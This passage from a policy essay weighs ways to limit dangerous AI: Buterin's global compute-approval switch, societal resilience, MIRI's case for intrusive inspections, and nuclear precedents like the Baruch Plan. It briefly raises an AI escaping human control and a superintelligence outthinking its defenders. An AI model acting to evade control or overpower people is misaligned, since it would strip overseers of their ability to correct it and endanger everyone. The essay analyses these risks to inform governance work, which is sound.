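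In a 2025 follow-up, Buterin added a fallback in case resilience was not enough. Large AI computers would need fresh approval every week from three international bodies, and the approval would work for every machine or for none. Withholding it in an emergency could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. This system could not enforce a monopoly, because nobody could use it to turn off a rival's computers while keeping their own running. It would still need a chip register or control of the factories to cover all the hardware.

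The case for resilience grows stronger as the compute threshold falls, because a ban has to reach further into society every year to prevent the same danger. Vaccines and secure software keep working no matter how many people have AI. A resilient society can also survive failing to detect a rival, which could ruin a monopolist's whole plan.

The main objection is that defense may be too slow or too difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have a strong advantage in bioterrorism and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so governments must restrict AI that could engineer weapons of mass destruction. Nielsen adds that neither Buterin nor Bostrom has explained how to make markets pay for protective technology when much of the benefit goes to people who do not buy it. Manheim values resilience against unknown dangers, but points out that engineers usually design systems to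 withstand only the failures they expect.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on their forecast of gradual progress. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which is evidence against gradual progress inside the laboratories but does not show how quickly the rest of the economy will change. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, resilience would fail completely, because no spam filter or vaccine would protect people from a system that could outthink everyone defending them. Resilience therefore protects better against criminals using AI than against an AI that escapes human control.

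### Would frightened governments open their doors?

A member of MIRI's team has answered doubts about invasive checks by arguing that if leaders believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone, they would accept inspections that seem unthinkable today, spend billions on improving them, and threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of any country that refused. The team member calls this "verification at gunpoint", using "gunpoint" as a metaphor for how serious the stakes would be.

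Such openness has some precedent. Under a 1987 treaty banning their medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. But shared fear has not usually been enough. As Bostrom observes, both superpowers knew throughout the Cold War that nuclear weapons could destroy them, yet they achieved only limited disarmament, and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms.

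The closest precedent for an enforced AI monopoly is the Baruch Plan, which failed. The United States proposed it in 1946, when no other country had atomic bombs. Under the plan, an international agency would control dangerous nuclear work and inspect every country, and the Americans would give up their bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Soviet leaders knew what the weapon could do, and this made them less willing to let its only owner keep it while inspectors toured their country.

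MIRI's reply therefore supports a universal ban better than a monopoly. A government convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it, would want to stop the monopolist too, while one that mainly feared domination would see the monopolist as the danger. A government would willingly accept one-sided inspections only if it believed that advanced AI was too dangerous for anyone except the country inspecting it.

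Governments can also consent only for territory they control. One reader asked MIRI's team what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from buying smuggled chips and hiring researchers who resented the ban. A team member agreed that this was a non-trivial problem, but replied that governments would crack down on smuggling and that few people have the necessary skills. That answer holds only if dangerous projects still need scarce chips and experts. If a gaming computer could replace the chips and an AI research agent could replace the experts, even a cooperative government would have to search its citizens' homes.
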